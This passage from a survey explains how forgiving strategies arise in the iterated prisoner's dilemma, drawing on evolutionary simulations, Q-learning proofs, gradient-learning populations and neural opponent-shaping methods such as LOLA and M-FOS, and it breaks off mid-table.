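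These simulations allowed any probability of cooperating, not just 0 or 1, which helps explain this result. With Axelrod's payoffs, a constant defector averages 3 against win-stay, lose-shift, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation. Against a player that returns to cooperation after only 90% of mutual defections, the defector averages 2.89. This slightly less forgiving version of the rule is therefore safer, and it could not have appeared in a simulation restricted to deterministic strategies.

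The winner changes again when strategies can remember more rounds. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes simulations in which CAPRI, a deterministic strategy that remembers the last three rounds, prevails over its rivals under a wide range of conditions.

### Populations that keep cycling

Random mutation can also stop a population from settling. Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Nowak simulated a finite population of always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat players in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005). Tit-for-tat displaced the defectors, unconditional cooperators spread among the tit-for-tat players, and defectors then returned to exploit them. Players made no errors, and under some conditions the population spent nearly all its time playing tit-for-tat. In the group's 2007 model, which had the same three strategies and a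 small error rate, the population spent nearly all its time playing always-defect. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) gives a mathematical account of the cycles and attributes them to chance fluctuations in a finite population.

Imhof and Nowak extended the approach to a continuous range of strategies in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of direct reciprocity* (2010). Everyone in the population uses the same strategy until a single mutant appears, with a strategy drawn from anywhere in the permitted range. The mutant's strategy then either takes over the population, with a probability calculated from the model, or disappears. Repeating this many times shows how much time the population spends with each strategy.

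No strategy wins permanently, because new mutants keep arriving. Imhof and Nowak also ran "knock-out" experiments, in which they removed one region of strategies and reran the process. They concluded that tit-for-tat only weakly helps cooperation to emerge, while always-cooperate, which forgives every defection, strongly helps defection to emerge.

The size of mutations matters as much as their frequency. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* contrasts Imhof and Nowak's method with adaptive dynamics, an older approach in which every mutant is almost identical to the residents. Small mutations make it hard for cooperation to evolve in a population of defectors, because cooperating is advantageous only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Residents who almost always defect have a reciprocity near zero, so any slightly more cooperative mutant does worse than they do. A large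 mutation can produce a tit-for-tat player in one step.

In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) treated the four memory-one probabilities as genes. Populations evolved to either cooperate or defect, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced, and how much players could remember. A simulation run at a single mutation rate is therefore weak evidence about whether evolution favours forgiveness in general.

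### Where Forgiver came from

Zagorsky and colleagues found their Forgiver strategy by testing all 26 deterministic rules with at most two internal states, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Players took turns to move, and win-stay, lose-shift cannot repair errors in that version of the game. Forgiver recovers from an accidental defection within three rounds. Earlier simulations had produced a probabilistic relative of Forgiver called Firm but Fair.

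The researchers started populations from many random mixes of the 26 rules and recorded where they ended up. The cost of cooperating was 1 throughout.

| Benefit b | Forgiver-led mixture | Grim trigger | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

(In the few remaining cases, a version of Forgiver that opens with a defection took the lead.)

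Forgiver never takes over. At b = 3 it makes up 83% of the winning mixture, and most of the rest are players who cooperate almost unconditionally. These cooperators can enter because they do slightly better against Forgiver than Forgiver does against itself. A few win-stay, lose-shift players survive by exploiting these cooperators, which helps keep the cooperators' numbers down. At b = 2 the mixture is much less friendly, consisting of Forgiver, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

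The starting mix strongly affects the outcome. With the payoffs that Zagorsky and colleagues report for b = 3, 5% errors and 100 rounds, Forgiver would need to make up about 64% of the population to overtake grim trigger if those were the only two strategies. In a random mix of 26 strategies, it starts at about 4% on average. Its success in 77% of runs therefore depends on the other strategies present, much as generous tit-for-tat depended on tit-for-tat in the 1992 simulations.

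More errors make forgiveness more useful but cooperation harder to establish. In these simulations, a higher error rate sharply reduced the chance of reaching the Forgiver-led mixture. Adding mutation made always-defect unstable, and populations drifted from it to grim trigger. Both grim trigger and the Forgiver-led mixture withstood mutation, which Zagorsky and colleagues attribute partly to allowing only a few strategies.

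### Strategies trained against a library of opponents

All these studies use strategies simple enough to write down in a line or two. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) instead trained much larger ones against more than 170 opponents. Some were lookup tables that chose a move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Others were finite state machines, which switch between internal states as the game goes on, or small neural networks that received 17 facts about the history of play.

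For most of these designs, training worked by selection. A program generated 40 candidates, scored them against the opponents, kept the best ten, and filled the other places with altered or recombined versions. It did this for 500 generations. The aim was the highest average payoff, with no reward for cooperating or forgiving as such. (For lookup tables with probabilities instead of fixed moves, the researchers used a different search method, particle swarm optimisation.)

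They then ran a tournament among 176 strategies, repeating it 50,000 times with 200 rounds per match. Without noise, trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit-for-tat never won. A lookup table averaged 2.955 points per round, while a hidden Markov model (a state machine with random transitions) and a 16-state machine scored within 0.003 of that.

A human-designed program called DBS won the tournament in which 5% of moves were flipped, scoring 2.573 points. DBS models its opponent's habits and treats an isolated departure from them as a probable accident, responding only if the departure recurs. A neural network and a state machine, both trained with noise, came second and third with 2.534 and 2.515. The 16-state machine trained without noise fell to tenth, and the lookup table that had won the tournament without errors dropped out of the top fifteen. The two strategies trained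 with noise also did well in the tournament without errors, finishing fifth and eleventh.

The leading trained strategies opened with cooperation and kept cooperating with other strong players, but they quickly punished weaker opponents that defected. Harper and colleagues report the same pattern for the top three strategies from the noisy tournament, though they show it in matches without errors. It is therefore unclear how those three respond to an accidental defection by an otherwise cooperative partner.

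*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) provides some evidence on how forgiving the trained strategies are, from a later tournament. The table shows how often three of them cooperated after each outcome in that tournament. Each outcome lists the strategy's own move first.

| Trained strategy | After CC | After CD (exploited) | After DC | After DD |
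|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| State machine trained with noise | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Memory-one, with probabilities | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

All three strategies have forgiveness rates close to one half, but they differ greatly in how often they cooperate after mutual defection. The lookup table does so four times in five, and the state machine one time in fourteen. These frequencies depend partly on which opponents the strategies met.

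The memory-one strategy is the easiest to analyse because four probabilities define it completely. It retaliates against only about half of all defections. Once it has retaliated, though, it keeps defecting for as long as the partner cooperates, and after mutual defection it cooperates only 12% of the time. If one of two copies defects by accident, they can return to mutual cooperation only when both happen to cooperate in the same round after a mutual defection, which has a probability of about 1.5%. On average this takes about 100 rounds, half the length of a match. Training without noise put no pressure on the strategy to avoid this, because two copies would never stop cooperating.

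Here too, the permitted design affected how forgiving the trained strategy was. When Harper and colleagues trained a lookup table that could remember only one round and could not randomise, it became the memory-one version of grim trigger, which forgives no defections. With the same aim and a similar pool of opponents, training a strategy that could use probabilities produced one that forgives half of them.

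### What tournament winners have in common

A single tournament can favour a strategy because of which other strategies enter. To reduce this problem, Glynatsi and colleagues ran about 45,600 tournaments with strategies drawn at random from a set of 195. They varied the number of players and the length of matches, and included noise in half the tournaments. No strategy did well in every type of tournament, although DBS's median placing was first when noise was 10% or less.

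The forgiveness rates of winners clustered around one half. A second cluster, near zero, appeared in tournaments without noise and in those where matches ended at random and could be short, but not in noisy tournaments. Most winners seldom cooperated after mutual defection, though some tried to restart cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore recommend being generous when there is noise and quick to retaliate when matches are short.

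In their results for all entrants, however, strategies with higher forgiveness rates tended to finish lower, and the correlation was stronger with noise (0.34) than without it (0.23). In a regression that accounts for other features of each strategy, forgiveness still carried a penalty under noise, but a smaller one than without noise.

Both patterns can hold if the best forgiveness rate lies somewhere in the middle, because a field with many overly tolerant strategies will show a negative overall trend even if the winners forgive half the time. The regression is linear, so it cannot detect a best value in the middle. The winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament, which suggests that the right amount of forgiveness depends on the field.

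Winning a tournament is also different from lasting in a population. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper et al., 2018) put 164 strategies through an evolutionary process in pairs. Strategies trained for total payoff were the best at invading. Those best at resisting invasion used "handshakes", opening sequences of moves that let a strategy recognise its own copies. Some handshakes emerged during training without anyone designing them. Handshakes protect cooperation by restricting it to copies, whereas forgiveness can extend it to other strategies after they defect.

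### Apologies that cost something

In all these games, a player can show that a defection was a mistake only through its later moves. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) also let simulated players apologize for a defection by giving up some of their payoff.

Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2, and games last ten rounds on average. Before a game starts, a player can pay 0.25 to propose an agreement that both will cooperate in every round. A player who breaks the agreement by defecting must pay the other 4, and the agreement ends. Each player also has a rule for what to do when no agreement is in force. The population has 100 members, who tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

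When players cannot apologize, the most successful ones propose an agreement, keep it, and defect for the rest of the game once it breaks down, even if the partner broke it by accident. This unforgiving response does better than going back to tit-for-tat, and the population still cooperates more than it would if agreements were impossible.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected keep the agreement going by paying the partner an amount γ as an apology. Defecting saves the player the cost of cooperating, c, so if γ is less than c, a player can profit by defecting and apologising in every round. Players who do this take over the population, and cooperation falls below the level that revenge alone would sustain.

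If the cost of apologising, γ, is greater than the cost of cooperating, c, players no longer gain by defecting on purpose, but an honest player can still apologise for an occasional mistake without losing too much. Players who cooperate, apologise and forgive then become the most common type. With c set to 1 and the penalty for breaking the agreement set to 4, they do best when γ is between these two values. When one move in ten is a mistake, they stay ahead until γ reaches about 7, above which revenge is again more successful.

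The minimum γ depends on the honest player's opponent. It must exceed c if the opponent is a cheat who also proposes agreements. If the cheat only accepts them, the honest player bears the whole cost of the proposal, so γ must exceed c plus three quarters of that cost, or about 1.19. These thresholds assume no errors and an evenly split population.

The payment avoids the limit on generosity because the victim receives γ − c each time the partner defects and apologises. As long as γ exceeds c, a player can forgive every defection without loss. Contrite tit-for-tat also puts the loss on the offender, but through a round of punishment instead of a payment. An apology without payment is equivalent to unconditional forgiveness, and in this model it helps only if the benefit of cooperation is large compared with its cost.

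In another version, each player had its own amount to offer as an apology and its own minimum to accept. Selection favoured amounts in much the same range, so the researchers did not have to set the amount themselves. Players who demanded more than they offered did badly. However, the model assumes that players always provide the compensation they owe. It also assumes that mutations are so rare that the population is nearly always uniform, which excludes lasting mixtures like the one led by Forgiver.

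*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a review of this line of work, reports that apologies are uncommon between players who have made no prior commitment to each other, especially when apologising is costly. Cost can keep apologies honest, but *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which models the evolution of guilt, explains that apologies can also work if they are impossible to fake, or if they are partly costly and partly hard to fake.

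## Simple learning rules whose outcome can be proved or traced

A learning program has to find a forgiving strategy by adjusting its own behaviour, unlike the players in an evolutionary simulation. Some learning rules are simple enough that researchers can prove their outcome or trace every step. The learners in these studies pursue only their own payoff, so any forgiveness they acquire is a by-product. Whether they acquire it depends on details such as their starting estimates and how fast each of them learns.

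### Q-learning with one round of memory

A Q-learner that remembers one round keeps a table of eight payoff estimates, one for each of its two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. After each round it updates only the estimate for the move it just made, using a learning rate α and a weight γ on future payoffs. It normally makes the move with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it tries the other one.

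Apart from these experiments, the learner always plays one of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. It can't settle on generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability one in three after being exploited, because the table can only favour cooperation or defection in that situation.

A strategy is a fixed point of this process if a learner who faces it ends up with entries that favour the same strategy. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* checks all sixteen strategies and finds that only always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are fixed points over some range of γ. Always-defect is one for every γ. Grim trigger requires γ above (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift requires a higher γ than grim trigger, and no γ is high enough with Axelrod's payoffs, so studies of Q-learners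 usually choose a smaller temptation payoff.

Tit-for-tat fails here, as it fails Boyd's test of stability, because the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner who has just defected is to forgive. With Axelrod's payoffs and γ at 0.9, forgiving is worth 30 in total and endless retaliation about 26.3, so the learner switches from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate. If the two players take turns learning, the partner then switches to always-defect, which is the best reply to always-cooperate, and the first player's best reply to that is to defect as well. Two players who start with tit-for-tat therefore reach permanent defection after three updates.

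(There is one exception. When T + S equals R + P, as in the donation form, tit-for-tat is just consistent with itself at a single value of γ, which in that form is c/b.)

All three fixed points have a forgiveness rate of zero. Win-stay, lose-shift differs from grim trigger only in cooperating after mutual defection, so the only kind of forgiveness these learners can sustain with a copy of themselves is return to cooperation. Even then, the advantage of cooperating over defecting can be small. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 6 for temptation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and γ is 0.9. A learner facing win-stay, lose-shift then values continued cooperation at 40 and a single defection at 39.3.

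### From always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Knowing the fixed points isn't enough to predict which one a learner will reach. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that a learner can start at always-defect and end at win-stay, lose-shift. They study strict self-play, in which a single table chooses both players' moves. The learner's initial estimates are optimistic, meaning higher than a future of mutual defection would justify.

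The proof follows the entries one at a time. The example below uses R = 4, P = 1 and γ = 0.9, so endless mutual defection is worth 10 and endless mutual cooperation is worth 40. It leaves out exploration for now and starts after a round of mutual defection, with the entries in the first row.

| | After DD: cooperate | After DD: defect | After CC: cooperate | After CC: defect | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
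| Start | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | Always-defect |
| First switch | 20 | just under 20 | 30 | 35 | Lose-shift |
| Second switch | about 25 | just under 20 | 30 | just under 30 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Long run | about 25 | just under 20 | 40 | just under 30 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

At first both players defect and earn 1 each round. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection gradually falls from 25 towards its true value of 10. When it drops below 20, the untested estimate for cooperating, the learner starts cooperating after mutual defection. It still defects after every other outcome, a rule that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift.

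The two players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperating after mutual defection earns 4, and its estimated value rises. Defecting after mutual cooperation leads back to mutual defection, and its estimated value falls from 35 towards 24.2, the true value of alternating. When that estimate drops below 30, the learner starts cooperating after mutual cooperation too. Both players then cooperate in every round, and the estimated value of doing so rises to 40.

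Each step requires a starting value in the right range. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at 5, the estimate for defecting would stop falling at 10 and stay higher, so the learner would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 22, the estimate for defecting there would settle at 24.2 and stay higher, so the players would alternate between cooperating and defecting forever. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, breaking any one of their conditions prevented the learner from reaching win-stay, lose-shift.

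Since the two players share a table, without exploration they always make the same move, and neither ever exploits the other. The entries for exploitation therefore keep their starting values, and these are the only reason the learner does not forgive an exploiter. It learns from experience only to cooperate after mutual defection, because defection returned less than its estimated value.

A second theorem allows exploration. The proof bounds how many exploratory moves are likely to occur before each switch and how far each one can shift an entry. If ε and α are both small enough, the entries keep their order, and the learner reaches either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Bertrand and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of ε and α. Small values usually led to cooperation, but none of the runs with ε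 = 0.2 did.

A programmer can set suitable starting values directly in a table, but not in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner against random moves. Because a random partner cooperates half the time, the learner learns to defect but ends up with high estimates of future reward. A small neural network that they pretrained this way also switched from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

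### Separate learners and random fluctuations

The proof depends on the shared table. Two learners with separate tables can hold different estimates and use different strategies, which makes the process much harder to analyse. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied this case with random starting values and Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. They asked separately which strategies are stable, how often learners find them, and what difference chance makes.

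Exploration affects stability because it makes the partner less predictable. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for temptation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for being exploited, win-stay, lose-shift is stable without exploration if the discount factor exceeds 0.5. According to the formula, this threshold rises to 0.60 if learners choose at random in a tenth of rounds, and to 0.73 if they do so in a fifth. If they do so in more than about a third of rounds, win-stay, lose-shift is not stable at any discount factor.

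But exploration can also destabilise grim trigger. A player who has fallen into mutual defection with a grim-trigger partner normally gains nothing by cooperating. If the partner sometimes cooperates at random, however, there is a small chance that both will cooperate in the same round and restore mutual cooperation. A sufficiently patient learner then has a selfish reason to try cooperating, because this chance outweighs the immediate loss. When a tenth of moves are random, grim trigger is no longer stable at discount factors above 0.90.

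To see how often learners find win-stay, lose-shift, Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from the updates by replacing each sampled payoff with its average. At best, 40–50% of random starting tables then led to that strategy, and only when the learning rate and exploration rate were both below about 0.1. Learners who moved all the way to the best reply at every update reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies.

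They then reintroduced chance by having the learners repeatedly play a few thousand rounds and update from that limited sample. The share of runs at win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%, and for many settings it came close to 100%. The shares at always-defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that random fluctuations move learners out of those strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) takes up the same idea, comparing the stability of win-stay, lose-shift with that of always-defect to explain how cooperation can last even if exploration doesn't fade to zero.

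Learners that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high cooperation, and learners that updated in batches needed about a tenth as many. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation in these simulations, and a rate of 0.03 slowed learning. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites, who found little cooperation between Q-learners in the 1990s, may have stopped their runs too early.

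### Populations that climb their own payoff gradient

The Q-learners above deal with a single partner. Wolfe and Plotkin study populations of 2,500 agents who all learn at once. Each agent has two probabilities, p for cooperating after the other player cooperates and q for cooperating after the other player defects. Agents ignore their own last move, so q applies both after an agent is exploited and after mutual defection. (Wolfe and Plotkin call p "reciprocity" and q "forgiveness", but here "reciprocity" still means p − q.) Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, so even an agent playing tit-for-tat occasionally makes a mistake.

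At every step, each agent calculates its average payoff against the whole population and changes p and q in the direction that raises this payoff fastest:

$$\mathbf{x}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{x}_i + \eta_i \nabla \Pi(\mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i = (p_i, q_i),$$

where Π is the average payoff and $\eta_i$ is the agent's learning rate. A value that would leave the permitted range stops at its edge. Nobody copies anyone else, looks ahead or cares about the group. In one version every agent has a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates vary evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

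The cost of cooperating, c, is half the benefit to the partner, b. As in the derivation of the limit on generosity, a partner whose reciprocity exceeds c/b, here one half, pushes an agent to raise both probabilities, and any other partner pushes it to lower both. The agent's strategy changes by the sum of these pushes. Both populations start with random strategies and pass through the same first two stages.

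**The collapse of forgiveness.** Among random strategies, only one in eight has a reciprocity above one half. The other seven push agents towards defection, so every agent starts to lower both p and q. The direction of learning changes once most of the population defects. Partners then rarely cooperate, so agents rarely use p, and it has almost no effect on their payoffs. In a population of only defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p.

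This change of direction makes learning rates matter. Fast learners go through the early period quickly and lose much of both probabilities. A slow learner that happened to start with a high p has lost little of either by the time the direction changes. It then loses its forgiveness but keeps its high p.

Both populations eventually reach an unforgiving state, in which every agent has the lowest possible q and agents differ only in p. The population with varied learning rates then has more outright defectors and a lower average p than the other population. But its highest values of p are higher, and these matter more than the average.

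Two strongly reciprocal agents keep answering each other's cooperation, so if either one cooperates a little more, the increase is repeated through many later rounds. In Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, an agent with a reciprocity of 0.9 gets an upward push from a partner like itself that is about 42 times as strong as the downward push from a defector. For a defector, the same ratio is only 1.5. A small group of reciprocators can therefore keep pushing one another upwards while the defectors around them stay where they are.

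Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates at this point to test whether the outcome was already settled. The varied population still became cooperative when they gave all its agents the same low rate, and the uniform population still ended in defection when they gave its agents varied rates. Varied rates help only during the collapse, by preserving some of the initial reciprocity.

**The move to generosity.** In the uniform population, p keeps falling and every agent ends up at always-defect. In the varied population, the reciprocators approach tit-for-tat and then become more forgiving, before any agent has left always-defect. Self-interest drives this rise in forgiveness, as it drove the earlier fall, because cooperating more, even after a defection, raises an agent's own payoff when its partners reward cooperation strongly enough. The defectors follow later, starting with the fast learners.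 By step 5,800 every agent has the highest possible p, and average forgiveness is 0.41.

**Settling at generous tit-for-tat.** Forgiveness keeps rising until it approaches one half, the limit at which exploitation starts to raise an agent's payoff. A few of the most forgiving agents then begin to lower p, and so sometimes defect against partners who cooperate. The others respond by forgiving less, which makes exploitation less rewarding, and most of the exploiters go back to cooperating with cooperators. At step 25,000, one exploiter still defected after about a third of its partners' cooperative moves. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the run for another ten billion steps with a weighted sample of 125 agents and much higher learning rates. The last exploiter almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators, and the others stayed close to a forgiveness of 0.499.

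### What the theorems establish

The first theorem gives two tests for the unforgiving state. The first test calculates an upper bound on the push on any agent. If the bound is negative, every agent's p falls and the bound stays negative, so the population reaches always-defect in a finite number of steps. The second test calculates the push on an outright defector. If that push is positive, the push on every other agent is at least as strong, so the population moves to tit-for-tat. In a population split between tit-for-tat players and defectors, with c/b at one half, the second test requires slightly more than a third to play tit-for-tat.

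The theorem's proof of defection applies to the full model, and the uniform population meets its condition by step 1,900. The proof of cooperation holds only if forgiveness stays fixed at its minimum, but in the full model agents become more forgiving as their partners become more reciprocal. The varied population also leaves the unforgiving state before it meets that proof's condition. The evidence that varied learning rates lead to generosity therefore comes from simulations.

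The second theorem covers a cooperative population in which every agent has the highest possible p. The only distribution in which no agent gains by changing its forgiveness is the one where every agent's forgiveness equals 1 − c/b minus the small error rate. If two agents differ in forgiveness, the less forgiving one gives more weight to its highly reciprocal partners and so can still gain by forgiving more.

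This resting point is not stable. A partner who plays generous tit-for-tat at the limit makes every strategy equally profitable, so a displaced agent gains nothing by returning. A further theorem shows that if all agents share one learning rate that is not too large, and all have moved to the same point with a reciprocity below c/b, the population never returns. Each agent then faces partners who reward cooperation too weakly, so p and q can only fall. When Wolfe and Plotkin raised the forgiveness of 250 agents with the same learning rate by only one millionth, the population ended up unforgiving and on course for permanent defection. When the learning rates varied, the same change drove the population away from generous tit-for-tat for a long time, but it eventually returned.

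They also simulated less uniform disturbances in 500 populations of 250 agents with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. In each population, they moved a random share of the agents, from 1% to all of them, by up to 0.01, choosing the direction separately for each agent. No agent returned to the highest p when the rates were equal, while every agent did when they varied. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that all agents move together, but the simulations leave little doubt about the difference.

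When Wolfe and Plotkin changed the benefit-to-cost ratio, populations defected at some low ratios however much their learning rates varied. At intermediate ratios, only populations with widely varying rates cooperated. The outcome was nearly certain in populations of 1,000 but much less predictable in populations of 10, where the initial number of strong reciprocators depends on chance.

### Other ways to preserve variety

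Agents with equal learning rates don't always end up defecting. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) studied 1,000 gradient learners with Axelrod's payoffs, the full set of memory-one strategies and the same learning rate. When each agent always learned with the same partner, nearly all pairs ended in mutual defection. When the agents changed partners at random after every update, average payoffs first fell and then rose to 3, the value of full cooperation. In a simpler version with only p and q, the agents first learned to defect, then learned to reward cooperation and forgive some defections.

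Wolfe and Plotkin attribute this result to the brief encounters. The update rule may also contribute, because McAvoy and colleagues' agents learn from one partner at a time. An agent at zero forgiveness cannot go lower, so meeting a defector leaves its forgiveness unchanged, while meeting a strong reciprocator raises it. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents average over all their partners before each update, which lets many defectors cancel out a few reciprocators. The two studies also use different payoffs and starting strategies, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributes to the contrast.

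The outcome depends on the learners' starting strategies. McAvoy and colleagues note that two learners who begin with always-cooperate end in mutual defection, while two who begin with tit-for-tat keep cooperating, even though both pairs behave identically at first. If everyone begins with always-defect, changing partners cannot produce cooperation. In a version of the game where taking turns exploiting each other scores higher than mutual cooperation, large populations learned to take turns, so these learners do not favour mutual cooperation in itself.

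Random noise can preserve variety too. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each update, a population with equal learning rates also settled near generous tit-for-tat. Noise did little for isolated pairs, and 98.9% of them had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. Slow learners, random partners and noisy updates all seem to help by keeping some reciprocal agents in the population until defectors have no one left to exploit.

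Exploration can have a similar effect, up to a point. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two learners who receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. The bonus makes an old preference fade unless the favoured move keeps earning more than the other. The learners play a prisoner's dilemma in a prosperous environment. Any defection ruins the environment for an average of 20 rounds, during which neither learner earns anything.

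With patient learners and a small bonus, about half of the starting points led to cooperation and the rest to defection. A moderate bonus eliminated the defecting outcome, so learners cooperated from every starting point. A large bonus also weakened the preference for cooperation. Geng and colleagues' learners respond only to the state of the environment, not to the partner's last move, so they have no forgiveness rate to measure. They recover from defection because their preference for it wears off, not because either learner forgives a particular defection.

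## Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a small table of estimates, a neural network can respond to a whole history of play or to an image of a grid, but this does not make it more forgiving. Two networks that learn independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, and most attempts to prevent this have produced agents that either play something close to tit-for-tat or exploit the other player.

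### Why independent learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of agents in a version of the game that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited. Adding 2 to every payoff gives the donation form with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent learned a strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, with one round of memory. Pairs that learned independently averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the −2 for constant mutual defection.

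These agents were naive learners. A naive learner works out how its payoff would change if it altered its own policy while its partner's stayed the same, and takes a step in the best direction:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

Here θ¹ and θ² are the two policies, V¹ is the agent's expected payoff and δ is the size of the step. The partner's policy changes after every update, but the calculation treats it as a constant, so it leaves out how the agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns next. A partner with random starting probabilities rewards cooperation no more than defection on average, so an agent gets a higher payoff by cooperating less. Both agents learn to do this, and soon there is no cooperation for either to reward.

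Larger networks do no better in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Foerster and colleagues found that independently trained agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, picked up coins of either colour.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

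In LOLA, a method by Foerster and colleagues, the agent predicts the step that a naive partner would take next, Δθ² = η∇V²(θ¹, θ²), where the gradient is with respect to θ² and η is the partner's learning rate. The agent then adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), taking into account how its policy affects the partner's step. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

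A simplified case in the donation form shows what the prediction adds. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x regardless of what happened before, and learns only by changing x. The agent cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and q after the partner defects. The partner's next learning step changes x by η[b(p − q) − c], and the agent gains b − c(p − q) per unit increase in x. The table gives the resulting pressure on p and q.

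| | From its payoff now | Added by shaping |
|---|---|---|
| **On p** (cooperating after cooperation) | −cx | +ηb[b − c(p − q)] |
| **On q** (cooperating after defection) | −c(1 − x) | −ηb[b − c(p − q)] |

(Like LOLA, this ignores the effect of p and q on how much a rise in x is worth.)

With b = 2, c = 1, η = 1 and all three probabilities at one half, naive learning puts a pressure of −0.5 on both p and q. Shaping adds 4 to the pressure on p and subtracts 4 from the pressure on q, so p now rises and q falls faster. The agent gains by making cooperation more rewarding for its partner, but forgiveness makes defection more rewarding too. In this case, shaping moves the agent towards tit-for-tat but away from generous tit-for-tat.

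In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −1.06, close to full cooperation. In most runs, each agent cooperated in the opening round, after mutual cooperation and after exploiting its partner, but defected after being exploited and after mutual defection. Its forgiveness rate was therefore near zero, although with these payoffs an agent can forgive up to about half of all defections before exploitation becomes profitable. Foerster and colleagues plot the probabilities without listing them, so the exact rates are not available. They matter because a forgiveness rate of 0.1 rather than 0 makes a large difference once errors occur.

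"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" reports a "probability of agents playing" tit-for-tat of 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners. The lower figure can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs learned to cooperate, because their average payoff would then have risen to about −1.8. When LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the probability fell to 66.4% and the average payoff to −1.17. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour. This share was about 60% when the agents had to infer their partner's policy from its moves.

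An agent earns more by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two its partner uses. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and another naive learner earned −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, the figures were −1.04 for LOLA and −1.54 for naive learning.

LOLA assumes that its partner is naive, so its prediction is wrong when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can steer the other without having to adapt. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that it can be disastrous in the game of chicken. In the paper's version of the game, an agent that drives straight at one that swerves gains 1, and each agent loses 100 in a head-on crash. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because both kept driving straight to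 make the other swerve. Later methods, which *LOQA* (2024) reviews, correct the false assumption or blend LOLA with a more stable rule.

### From reciprocity to extortion

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole course of learning as a single game of 100 steps. In each step, M-FOS chooses a policy for an entire episode, and the partner then learns from that episode. M-FOS trains to maximise its total payoff over all 100 steps, so it can accept early losses that make the partner more profitable later. It does not need a formula for how the partner learns.

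The table shows the average payoff of each row's method against each column's.

| | Against M-FOS | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | −1.01 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| **Naive learner** | −2.14 | −1.98 | −1.52 |
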